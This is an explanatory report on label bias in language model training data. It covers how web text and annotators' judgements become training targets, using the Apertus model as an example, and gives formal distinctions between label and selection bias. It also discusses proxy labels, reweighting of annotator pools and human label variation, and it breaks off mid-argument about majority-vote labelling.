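# Label bias in language model training data: annotators' judgements and unfiltered web text

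## How text and human judgements become training targets

Label bias is a systematic slant by social group, such as race, gender or dialect, in the answers that a language model learns to reproduce. A language model is a program that predicts text. It learns most of what it can do by comparing its predictions with recorded answers, called *labels* or *training targets*, and adjusting its internal numbers to bring later predictions closer to them. People supply most of these answers. Some are paid to rate comments or rank a chatbot's replies, but far more contribute unknowingly, by writing web pages that a developer later collects. The answers reflect people's opinions, habits of speech and prejudices as well as their knowledge, and the model learns from all of these in the same way.

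### One model from web page to chatbot

Most developers publish little about their training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that even when anyone can download a model, its developers often don't publish the exact data mixture and filtering steps. Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, is an exception. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its development and release the scripts, which makes it a convenient example.

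The first stage is pre-training, and here the target is the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then looks up the token that the writer in fact used and penalises the model by

penalty = −log p(actual next token | the text before it).

The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Suppose that in some corpus the words "the nurse said that" are followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that matches the corpus, with 0.9 and 0.1, has an average penalty of 0.33, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes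 the model to match what people wrote, which may or may not be accurate about nurses.

Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in this way, in 1,811 languages. Its developers exempted about 0.3 trillion of them from the penalty so that the model would not memorise passages word for word. The text came mainly from web pages, with smaller shares from Wikipedia, program code, books and the proceedings of the European Parliament. Few of the people who wrote it had any say in its use. A site's owner can refuse AI crawlers through a file called robots.txt, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to pages crawled as far back as 2013, which removed roughly 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Someone who left a comment on the site ten years ago cannot use robots.txt to refuse, because only the owner controls that file.

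Before pre-training, the Apertus team ran a content filter over part of the collection, which removed some of the language model's potential training targets. For nine languages, the team trained a separate classifier on text annotated with scores for bias concerning race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion and ability, and for violence and abuse. Any text with a total score above zero was labelled toxic. These labels were the classifier's targets, and training penalised it for departing from them. The team then discarded the 5% of documents in each language that the classifier scored highest, so even a language with very little abusive text online would lose 5%. The language model never trains on the deleted documents, so human judgements of what is toxic help determine which sentences it learns to continue.

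A pre-trained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Developers next teach it to answer through instruction tuning, in which they show it prompts paired with example answers. The target is the whole recorded answer, and the model is again penalised, token by token, for giving that wording low probability. Apertus was tuned on about four million such pairs. Over a million were multilingual conversations from a single existing collection, nearly 900,000 were questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, about 46,000 concerned Romansh, and 226 dealt with a charter of principles that the team had written for the model.

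It is hard to say who wrote the answers in an instruction set. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, report that people wrote the answers from scratch in a few sets, while many others come from templates or an earlier model's output, and that the automated share is growing. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up their style as well as their content. The Apertus developers searched their training pairs for names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" and removed the matches, because they feared their model would imitate another company's style or misidentify its own origin.

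In the last stage, preference training, the target is a ranking or score instead of a fixed text. Developers collect several replies to one prompt and have them judged against each other. For Apertus, the penalty grows with the gap between how far the model has raised a reply's probability and how well that reply ranks against ten of the model's own replies. The Apertus team had about 450,000 prompts. For the roughly 380,000 it considered uncontroversial, the scores came from a *reward model*, a second model that other developers had trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse replies, selected by people and AI together. For the roughly 73,000 controversial prompts, a third model graded each reply from 1 to 9 against the charter. Both kinds of score depend indirectly on human opinion. The team used human opinion more directly to check its sorting of prompts, by asking volunteers from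 two Swiss universities whether questions were ideologically controversial. The volunteers were unanimous on 52% of the items.

### What "uncensored" means for a corpus

An unfiltered or uncensored corpus is one from which nobody has removed hateful, sexual or stereotyped text. In practice this is a matter of degree, and filtering can vary even within one model's training data. The Apertus team ran a toxicity filter on its general English web text, but used neither a quality filter nor a toxicity filter on languages outside the twenty with the most text, because they had too little text to discard any.

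The closest thing to a raw corpus is a research collection built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes it as the text of the whole archive up to 2023, extracted from the page code and totalling 240 trillion tokens. The paper reports experiments comparing models trained on random samples of this collection with models trained on filtered sets. Developers usually filter the corpora for models that people use. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* lists heuristic filtering among the steps used to build WebText, C4 and the Pile, three influential early collections. *OLMo* (2024), on an openly documented American model, distinguishes two kinds of filtering: a quality filter, which looks for well-formed and informative prose, and a content filter, which removes what the developers consider unacceptable.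 Toxicity detection is now an ordinary part of the pipeline, though it often gives mixed results, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) write in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that developers typically train on "uncurated Internet-based data". "Uncurated" is too strong for nearly all current corpora, but it is fair in the sense that content filters can miss biased statements. These filters consist of word lists and classifiers, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) finds that they most often target hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual material. A calmly worded claim that women make poor engineers contains no listed word and may well pass.

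### Writers, subjects, annotators and users

Discussions of bias often conflate four groups: the people who write a text, the people it is about, the people who label it, and the people who will use the resulting model. Existing terms do not clearly separate these groups. Ziems and colleagues, for example, use "data subjects" for the people whose online writing fills the corpora, but a reader might expect the phrase to mean the people whom the writing describes.

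Suppose a woman posts to a friend, "Happy birthday to my favourite bitch, I'd be lost without you." The post is about the friend and, through the word "bitch", about women in general. The annotator, perhaps a man in another country, sees the sentence among several hundred others, with no names attached, and has to label it "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The user could be a teenager whose chat service relies on the trained model to hide abusive messages. The writer means the word affectionately and the friend takes it that way, but the annotator may see an insult, in which case the teenager finds a birthday greeting blocked. In pre-training, the same post would need no annotator, because its own words would be the targets.

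In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether annotators from the group a slur targets agree on its use when the community has *reclaimed* it, that is, taken it up as a sign of solidarity. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women, and asked members of those communities whether they would report each post as hate speech. Agreement was low for all three. On Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the annotators reached 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the slur aimed at women. Agreement was only slightly higher when they were told to assume that the author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they were told to assume an outsider (0.15). The study had 21 annotators, recruited through networks of AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues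 do not claim that they represent anyone else. Their disagreement is still enough to show that people who share an identity do not always interpret a post the same way.

Annotators also do not always choose which values their labels express, because project managers and clients write the instructions, as Ziems and colleagues observe. The pool of annotators may be very small. Peking University, for example, hired 28 people for one well-known set of preference labels. Models affect people who never use them, such as a patient whose doctor uses one to write up notes. Nobody in the process has to consult these people or the people the text is about.

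### Stereotype, toxicity and aggregation

Definitions of *stereotype* differ on whether a stereotype has to be negative. Gallegos and colleagues define it as a negative and generally immutable abstraction about a social group, as when a model links "Muslim" with "terrorist". *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses a wider definition from earlier work, which covers traits that people broadly associate with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies. A later survey recounts a case in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation that described "Kelly" as warm and amiable and "Joseph" as a natural leader. Only the wider definition covers this case, because calling someone warm isn't negative. That makes it the better guide to training data, where unequal praise can be as regular a pattern as abuse.

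*Toxicity* is the usual umbrella label for text that people judge rude, abusive or hateful, but its definition also varies. Gallegos and colleagues reserve it for offensive language that attacks a social group or incites hatred or violence against it. The most widely used definition comes from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments automatically. Discourse, which makes forum software, quotes that definition, under which a toxic comment is a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make you leave the conversation. Google trained the scorer by asking people to rate comments from very toxic to very healthy. A rude comment about someone's cooking could be toxic under Perspective's definition but not under Gallegos and colleagues'. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorted 223 papers that used the service by purpose, and found that 29 used it to filter training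 data and 61 to evaluate language models. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close at the end of 2026.

Since ratings like these vary from person to person, dataset builders usually collect several per item and combine them into one, a step called *aggregation*. If three of five annotators judge the birthday post not toxic and two judge it toxic, a majority vote records "not toxic" and discards the disagreement. An average records 0.4, which preserves the disagreement but not who disagreed. If the two who called it toxic are the only women among the five, both methods lose the fact that might explain the split. Gallegos and colleagues warn more generally that aggregated data can hide groups that need different treatment and produce a model that represents only the majority.

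### Where the name comes from

"Label bias" has two other technical meanings, neither of which concerns social groups. The older one is a flaw in maximum-entropy Markov models, which tag sequences, for instance by marking each word of a sentence as a noun or a verb. At each step, the model divides a total probability of one among the tags that can follow the current tag. If only one tag can follow, it gets the full probability regardless of what the next word is. Conditional random fields, a later design, avoid this problem by comparing whole sequences of tags.

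In its newer meaning, label bias is the tendency of models answering multiple-choice or yes/no questions from a prompt to favour certain options regardless of the question. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) measured this in ten models on 279 tasks, by how far a model's average probabilities lie from an even split. An average of 0.55 for "yes" and 0.45 for "no" scores 0.05. Scores reached 0.25 when the prompt contained no worked examples, and much of the bias remained after attempts to correct it. A model could show this bias even if every label in its training data were correct.

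This report uses "label bias" as surveys on fairness do. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) lists three main sources of bias. *Training data bias* comes from prejudice and lopsided representation in the text, such as a statement that all programmers are male and all nurses female. *Embedding bias* lies in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words, as when "nurse" ends up close to feminine words and "doctor" close to masculine ones. *Label bias* arises when annotators' personal beliefs or stereotypes affect the labels for instruction tuning. The paper adds that human feedback in preference training brings in subjective notions in the same way. On annotators, it cites a 2019 study of racial bias in hate speech detection by Maarten Sap and colleagues. That study examined labels for a classifier, so applying its findings to chatbots requires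 separate evidence.

Hovy and a co-author also list the data and the annotation process separately among five sources of bias, and Columbia University's lecture notes *Bias, Fairness, and Privacy* separate writers' biases from annotators' beliefs. The distinction is clear for a classifier because the label is separate from the comment, but in pre-training the text itself supplies the labels. When a model trains on a sentence saying that all nurses are female, the word "female" is the label, and the penalty for failing to predict it is the same as for any other label.

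## Label bias and selection bias

Training data can be faulty in two ways. The people who wrote the texts may not resemble the people the model will serve, or the labels attached to the texts may be wrong. Researchers often call both faults "bias" without saying which they mean. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) describes one strand of work in which the word covers skewed class proportions, subjective labelling and inconsistent annotation. This ambiguity mainly causes harm when someone tries to repair the data, because a remedy for one fault can leave the other untouched or make it worse.

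### The definitions in symbols

Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, define label bias and selection bias by comparing two distributions. P is the intended distribution (they call it "ideal"), and Q is the distribution found in the data or in the model's output. Y is the label, and A is a human attribute such as age, gender or dialect. The subscript s marks the source population, whose texts supply the training data, and t marks the target population, whose texts the model will process.

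Label bias is

Q(Y_s | A_s) ≁ P(Y_s | A_s).

The bar means "given" and ≁ means "differs substantially from". Among people who share an attribute, the recorded labels occur in different proportions from the intended ones. If one in ten of the older writers' posts in a collection is abusive but annotators marked two in ten as abusive, the collection has label bias by age. Shah and colleagues trace such errors to annotators who do not represent the relevant population, who lack expertise the task needs, or who bring stereotypes to it, as Sap and colleagues found with posts by Black writers.

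Selection bias is

Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t).

This formula, which contains no label, means that the mix of people behind the training data differs from the mix of people where the model will be used. A collection in which one post in ten comes from a pensioner has selection bias if a pensioners' forum uses the resulting model, but may have none if a national newspaper does.

The standard example of selection bias is the "Wall Street Journal effect", which Hovy and Søgaard first documented in 2015. Developers traditionally trained part-of-speech taggers, programs that mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on Wall Street Journal articles from the 1980s and 1990s. Middle-aged white men wrote most of these articles, and the taggers are most accurate on text by similar authors. In theory, errors increase the more a writer differs from the average Journal author of that time. This is purely selection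 bias, because the training data contained too little text by other kinds of writers but the labels are correct. For example, "market" is a noun in "the market fell", whoever labels it.

Either fault can produce two kinds of harm in the finished model. An *outcome disparity* exists when the predictions for a group, written Ŷ, depart from the intended distribution:

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A).

An *error disparity* exists when the model makes larger errors for one group than for another. With ε = |Y − Ŷ| for the size of the error, and i and j for two groups,

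Q(ε | A_i) ≁ Q(ε | A_j).

Captioning systems show an outcome disparity when they mention women too often in pictures with ovens and men too often in pictures with snowboards. The Wall Street Journal taggers show an error disparity. Both definitions come from research on admission tests, according to which a test can be biased in one use and unbiased in another. Shah and colleagues therefore treat bias as a property of a model in a particular use.

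An experiment in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) shows that wrong labels alone can cause an error disparity in a text model. The experimenters randomly flipped some of the toxicity labels in CivilComments, a public collection of rated comments, at rates that depended on the racial group concerned, and fine-tuned a toxicity classifier on the result. They then measured each group's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. The AUC was about 0.14 higher for the white group than for the Black group. Because the experimenters chose the flipping rates, the size of this gap is not evidence of how large the gap is in ordinary datasets.

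Shah and colleagues combine the two faults as follows.

| | Some labels wrong | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sample does not represent the target population | selection bias and label bias | selection bias |
| Sample represents the target population | label bias | no bias |

"No bias" here describes only the data, since a model can still exaggerate a small difference in them. The cells are also hard to tell apart in practice, because choosing whom to include can change the proportions of the labels. In a 2015 competition, for example, teams had to use Twitter posts to distinguish people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from people with depression. The organisers took the labels from people's public statements about their own diagnoses and included equal numbers of people with each condition. The entries scored AUCs above 0.85, which was surprising for a distinction that clinicians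 find difficult. The people with PTSD were older, and the classifiers were assigning nearly every older person to that group. The organisers later added people to match the two groups in age and gender.

Every label in that competition could have been correct, yet the proportion of each diagnosis among older people was far from the intended one. The formula for label bias, read literally, would apply to this case. The verbal definition and the table exclude it because they require wrong labels. Distinguishing label bias from selection bias in symbols as well requires a model of how the data became biased.

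### The same rate from two faults

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) supply such a model in *How to be fair?* They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, with distribution P, and a process that distorts P into P_D, the distribution of the data. For a forum post, let x be the wording, a the writer's group, and y the label (1 for offensive, 0 for inoffensive).

Under label bias, all the posts stay in the data but some labels switch. If annotators wrongly flag a share f of a group's inoffensive posts and miss a share m of its offensive ones, then

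P_D(1 | x, a) = (1 − m) · P(1 | x, a) + f · P(0 | x, a).

The observed probability is a linear function of the true one. The posts themselves have not changed, so P_D(x, a) = P(x, a).

Under selection bias, the labels are correct but some posts are missing. If the data keep a share k₁ of a group's offensive posts and a share k₀ of its inoffensive ones, then

P_D(1 | x, a) / P_D(0 | x, a) = (k₁ / k₀) · P(1 | x, a) / P(0 | x, a).

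Selection therefore multiplies the odds, meaning the probability that a post is offensive divided by the probability that it isn't.

The proofs assume that there are only two labels, and that whether a label switches or a post goes missing depends only on the writer's group and the true label. The second assumption is doubtful for language, because annotators tend to mislabel posts that contain particular words and label other posts by the same group correctly. Favier and colleagues accept it as a simplification that makes the mathematics possible, and acknowledge that the results may not model the real world perfectly.

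Suppose group B has written 1,000 posts, of which 100 are offensive. Annotators recognise all 100 but wrongly flag 180 (20%) of the other 900, so 280 of the 1,000 posts, or 28%, are labelled offensive. Suppose instead that every label is correct, but the collection includes only 257 of the 900 inoffensive posts. Then 100 of the 357 posts collected are labelled offensive, which is again 28%.

The log-likelihood ratio, which Shah and colleagues recommend for measuring such gaps, is the same in both cases: 2(ln 0.10 − ln 0.28), or about −2.1, where zero would be a perfect match. It measures how far the data are from the intended rate but does not identify the cause. The scores of individual posts do differ between the two cases. Under label bias, a model that learns the data perfectly gives a post the score 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the post's true probability of being offensive. Under selection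 bias, it multiplies the post's true odds of being offensive by 3.5.

| True probability | Score under label bias | Score under selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Label bias does the most damage to plainly harmless posts, and selection bias to borderline ones. Which is worse for group B depends on how the forum uses the scores. If the forum hides everything that scores above 0.5, it will hide group B's posts with a true probability above 0.375 under label bias, and those above 0.22 under selection bias. If a cautious forum hides everything above 0.15, it will hide all of group B's posts under label bias, but under selection bias it will still leave visible those with a true probability below about 0.05.

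### Which corrections recover the fair distribution

A common way to make a model fairer is to penalise it during training for any difference between the groups' average scores. This *parity constraint* makes sense if the groups really do have equal rates. Favier and colleagues find that, in that case, whether the constraint recovers the fair distribution depends on the kind of bias in the data.

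Suppose group A also has 1,000 posts, 100 of them offensive, and all are collected and correctly labelled. In group B, suppose 100 posts contain a certain slur and 90 of those are offensive, while the other 900 posts include 10 offensive ones. A model that scored posts by these true rates would give 0.90 to group B's posts with the slur and about 0.01 to the rest. Under label bias, all of group B's posts are still in the data, so this model's average score for B is 0.10, the same as for A. The model satisfies the constraint, so the constraint pushes training in a sensible direction.

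Under selection bias, about 93 posts with the slur remain, but only about 264 without it. The same truthful model now averages 0.24 for group B and 0.10 for group A. Under the constraint, this gap counts as unfair, so enforcing it moves the model's predictions away from the truth. Favier and colleagues prove that some gap must remain whenever selection skews the mix of labels in one group but not the other, unless the wording carries no information about the label.

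*Reweighing*, an older method by Kamiran and Calders, weights each item so that group and label become statistically independent. Favier and colleagues show that its formula is the inverse of the one for selection bias, provided that the overall rate of offensive posts in the data is right. In the example, the overall rate is too high, with 200 offensive posts among the 1,357 collected, so reweighing would give both groups a rate of 14.7%, which is also too high. Used against label bias, reweighing would reduce the weight of group B's 280 flagged posts, but 180 of them would still be wrongly flagged.

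Simulations give the theory partial support. In experiments by Wick and colleagues, a parity constraint worked under selection bias only when the researchers measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample, which did not need labels. Favier and colleagues compared several methods on artificial data and found that adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to hide group membership, worked best against label bias but did poorly against selection bias. Reweighing did worse than they expected, even against selection bias. Favier and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this, but they suspect that random forests, the type of classifier they used, respond weakly to the weights.

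*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) argues that constraints on a model's predictions cannot address errors in the labels. This is too strong if the groups' true rates are equal, because a parity constraint can then correct the averages. Even so, a model can flag the right number of posts in each group but choose the wrong posts. The paper instead estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes on test items, and treats the most influential examples as possibly mislabelled. This method needs a correctly labelled test set.

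Favier and colleagues also acknowledge that several different distortions could usually have produced the same dataset, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge. Their recovery formulas preserve the ranking of posts within each group, so applying them amounts to choosing a different threshold for each group.

### When training and test populations diverge

If a group is missing from the training data, adding text from that group helps. Sentences by other kinds of writers would help the Wall Street Journal taggers, and in the 1,000-post example, collecting the missing 643 inoffensive posts would bring group B's rate back to 10%. More text labelled the same way doesn't reduce label bias. If the same annotators label another 100,000 of group B's posts and wrongly flag inoffensive ones at the same rate, group B's rate in the data will still be 28%, only measured more precisely.

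Asking more annotators to label each post can help, but only if they make different mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat annotation as a measurement and split the error in a label into

error = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Here β_j is the difficulty of item j, ρ_i is a stable tendency of annotator i, and σ_ijt is the noise on occasion t, caused for example by tiredness. Averaging over many annotators reduces the noise and evens out individual tendencies, but it does not change β_j. A prejudice shared by all annotators about certain posts would end up in β_j, because they would all make the same mistake on the same items.

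If five annotators each wrongly flag 20% of the inoffensive posts, independently of one another, a majority vote wrongly flags only about 6%, and group B's observed rate drops from 28% to about 15%. If all five wrongly flag the same posts, the observed rate stays at 28%.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) directly compared selection bias and label bias on five datasets of personal records and two of medical images. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable, but left the test data unchanged. They then measured how much the share of truly favourable cases that the model recognised differed between the groups.

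The gap between men and women in predictions of whether someone earned over $50,000 began at 0.08. It rose to 0.09 when the researchers removed 80% of the women from the training data and to 0.21 when they removed all of them. Flipping 20% of the high-earning women's labels also produced a gap of 0.21, and flipping all of them produced 0.55. For chest X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when the researchers removed all the women and to 0.48 when they flipped all the women's positive labels. The researchers conclude that the literature overemphasises underrepresentation.

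That conclusion may not carry over to text. Leaving a group out of the data does little harm if the same features predict the same outcome for everyone, which is plausible for a table of jobs and qualifications. But groups use different words for the same thing and the same words for different things, which can lead to problems like the Wall Street Journal effect.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared including the disadvantaged group, with 20% of its favourable labels flipped, with leaving it out. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but only one of those six differences was larger than its own standard deviation. The result is a reason for caution about adding badly labelled data, but it is far from enough to justify excluding the group.

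Testing can hide either fault because developers commonly set aside a random part of a dataset as a test set, which then has the same writers and annotators as the training set. A model that copied the annotators' mistakes would get a perfect score. A model that correctly flagged only group B's 100 offensive posts would appear to have missed 180 of 280 offensive posts and to be right only 82% of the time.

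Fresh test data drawn from the people who will use the model can reveal selection bias. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing, examines the reverse error, in which an auditor misjudges a model's fairness by testing it on the wrong population. One example is an income model trained on Californians and tested on people in other states. Even a new sample that matches the users well does not reveal label bias if it is labelled by the same pool of annotators as the training data, so an auditor has to have other people relabel some of it.

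### Proxy labels

Many labels stand in for something that nobody can measure directly. Such a *proxy label* causes label bias if its relationship to the real quantity differs between groups. The best-known case is an American healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' future costs as a measure of their need for care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. This bias came from using cost as the label, and could have arisen even if every recorded cost was accurate.

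Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, reanalysed the case with synthetic records that match the size and structure of the original data. They first trained a model to predict spending without race as an input. At the score where patients could be considered for extra care, white patients had higher costs than Black patients and fewer chronic illnesses. When the researchers added race as an input, the difference in costs at that score disappeared, but the difference in chronic illness grew. A developer looking only at costs might have called the model fair. To detect the problem, the researchers needed a second measure that they were willing to assume was unbiased, and they leave open how to detect a biased proxy without one.

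A proxy's bias can reach a text model even if the developer removes every explicit mention of the group. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20. They treated the scores as correct, then raised men's by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount. They used an embedding model to turn the essays, letters and other documents into lists of numbers, and trained a simple regression to predict the altered scores from those numbers, without gender as an input. They then made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions for the two.

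They prove that, for labels distorted in this way,

bias with altered scores = bias with original scores + 2b · g.

Here g is how much the probability that an application comes from a man, as estimated from its embedding, rises when its cues are male rather than female. It was 0.91, and a model could distinguish men's applications from women's with an AUC of 99.6%. Giving each man one extra point and taking one from each woman would therefore add about 1.8 points to the gap. If the embedding contained no information about gender, g would be zero and the model would learn none of the added bias. Ceccon and colleagues saw a similar pattern, as label bias did least harm in the two datasets whose other features contained the least information about the group.

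The term for the original scores was −0.64, with a margin of 0.56, so the model slightly favoured women even before anyone had altered a label. This makes the cause of a bias harder to diagnose. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualities that influenced the scores and were correlated with gender, and that the model used gender as a substitute. Missing information about applicants could also explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalised the word "women's" in CVs, which people usually blame on prejudiced hiring records.

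Proxy labels and selection bias also occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar et al., 2022) describes a university that uses grades as a proxy for intellectual potential. Discrimination may lower one group's grades, which is label bias, and only admitted students have university grades, which is selection bias. A website that keeps moderators' verdicts only on comments that users reported would have both problems.

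### The unrepresentative annotator pool

Suppose that most of the annotators for a dataset are young men, that young men flag fewer posts than other people do, and that everyone labels carefully. Shah and colleagues count unrepresentative annotators among the causes of label bias, although this is also a sampling fault in one sense. In their formulas, A describes the people behind the texts. The dataset has the right posts by the right writers, so Q(A_s) is fine, and the fault appears in the labels, Y.

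*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) corrects an unbalanced pool of annotators with the methods pollsters use for an unbalanced sample. Each annotator receives a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose the population is half lenient and half strict, and a post has labels from six lenient annotators and three strict ones. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75 for the lenient annotators and 0.5 ÷ 0.33 = 1.5 for the strict ones. Each strict label should therefore count twice as much as a lenient one, so the method adds one copy of each strict label.

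The team tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They used the real annotators' answers to estimate the probability that each tweet would be called offensive, then simulated lenient and strict annotators by lowering or raising that probability by 5 to 30 percentage points. If half of all people would call a tweet offensive and the shift is 30 points, lenient annotators flag it 20% of the time and strict ones 80%. A pool of nine lenient and three strict annotators flags it 35% of the time on average, although the population is evenly divided.

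Classifiers trained on the unbalanced pools gave less accurate probabilities for offensive language, and the error grew with the size of the shift. Copying the strict labels reduced the error to about the level of a balanced pool. The F1 score, a common measure based only on yes-or-no decisions, barely differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only F1 would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the correction made no clear improvement except on tweets that the annotators disagreed about. The simulation had only two types of annotator, and its designers knew which was which. In a real project, the weights help only if they are based on characteristics that influence people's labels, which are difficult to find.

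The case is best described as label bias caused by sampling, which suggests recruiting more of the underrepresented annotators or giving their labels more weight. Collecting posts by different writers would not help. Weighting would not help either if the bias has another cause, such as instructions that mislead all annotators equally.

Pre-training makes label bias and selection bias even harder to tell apart, because each text supplies its own labels. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often in a corpus than intended, the cause may be that most people write this way or that the crawler missed the pages of those who don't. Adding a page changes both the mix of writers and the labels. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating the associations inside word representations as a separate source of bias, *semantic bias*, whose relevant population is words in context rather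 than people.

### Choosing the intended distribution

All these definitions compare the data with an intended distribution, but somebody has to choose that distribution. The choice is easy for a part-of-speech tagger. It is harder for a model completing "the computer scientist said that", where "she" could appear as often as women work in the field, which matches the facts, or half the time, which expresses a hope. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, concede that the fair distribution they aim for is an idealised condition that nobody observes in practice. Rateike and colleagues assume that potential is equally distributed between social groups.

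The choice of what counts as a fair world can decide whether label bias is a possible explanation. One of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets contains 63 men and 37 women, each with a degree and a favourable or unfavourable outcome. Nobody with only a bachelor's degree has a favourable outcome. Three-quarters of the men and half of the women with a master's do, as do all of the men and two-thirds of the women with a doctorate. If a fair world means equal chances for people with the same degree, label bias accounts for the data, since the women's chances are two-thirds of the men's at every level.

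If a fair world means equal success rates for men and women overall, the kind of label bias the paper models cannot have produced these data. The men's outcomes are certain at both ends, so none of their labels can have been altered and their true rate must be the observed 71%, while the women's true rate can be at most 41%. A second dataset in the paper shows the opposite pattern, fitting label bias under the second idea of fairness but not under the first.

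Shah and colleagues accept that people may never agree on an ideal distribution, but argue that agreeing on a direction may be enough, such as moving towards an even split of pronouns for computer scientists. They add that the framework can accommodate standards that change over time. This is reasonable when everyone wants to move the same way. A team can then judge whether one dataset is better than another, though they still can't tell when to stop. For judgements of offence, people may disagree about the direction as well, because flagging fewer of one group's posts gives its members more freedom to speak but gives the people they write about less protection.

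## When a subjective judgement counts as a bias

Suppose four of five annotators label the post "I hate boomers" as "hate speech" and one labels it "not hate speech". Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, use this post as an example of a text whose meaning is clear but whose label is debatable, because people disagree about whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. The dissenting label could be a random error, a systematic bias or human label variation, and the dataset would look the same in each case.

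### Three readings of one label

A label is a random error if the annotator pressed the wrong key or was having an unusual day. One crowd worker in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) described choosing "non-hate speech" when in a mood to think the whole world was too sensitive. Asking the same person again can expose such errors. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators were each shown 80 hidden repeats of items they had already labelled. One changed 19 labels and the other changed 13.

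The label reflects a systematic bias if the project's instructions protect people of every age and the annotator regularly excuses insults aimed at older people. Repeating the question next week wouldn't reveal the bias, because the annotator would give the same answer, but asking them to label "I hate millennials" might, by showing whether they also excuse insults aimed at younger people.

A subjective judgement is human label variation rather than bias if the annotator has a defensible reason that the instructions don't rule out. For example, they may believe that hate speech requires a target with a history of persecution, and apply that standard consistently, including to attacks on millennials. Plank proposed the term in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (2022) for plausible differences between labels. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the people involved cannot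 all be right.

Chew and colleagues add this kind of variation to their model of labelling error by giving each annotator a personal "true" label:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij.

Here μ_j is the shared interpretation of item j, and δ_ij is annotator i's stable departure from it. An annotator can still make mistakes by their own standard. Someone who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it in posts like "Whatever you say, boss" is making a consistent error. Labelling those posts inoffensive is not an error for an annotator who considers sarcasm harmless.

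Bias and variation are harder to distinguish from each other than from random error, because both are stable and can follow group lines. Suppose annotators over 60 flag "I hate boomers" and annotators under 30 don't. If the dataset is meant to record what people of different ages find hateful, this difference is part of what it should record. If the dataset is meant to apply a policy that protects every age group, the younger annotators' labels are biased. Their reasoning may be identical in both cases, so whether their labels are biased depends on the intended distribution.

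### The argument for a single right label

Builders of labelled datasets have traditionally relied on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. Each text has one right label.
2. Annotators perceive that label imperfectly, so their answers contain noise.
3. Annotators are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, so the noise tends to cancel out.
4. The majority's label is therefore probably right, and an annotator who departs from it has probably made an error.

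The assumption of independent mistakes often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because a vote cannot remove a shared mistake.

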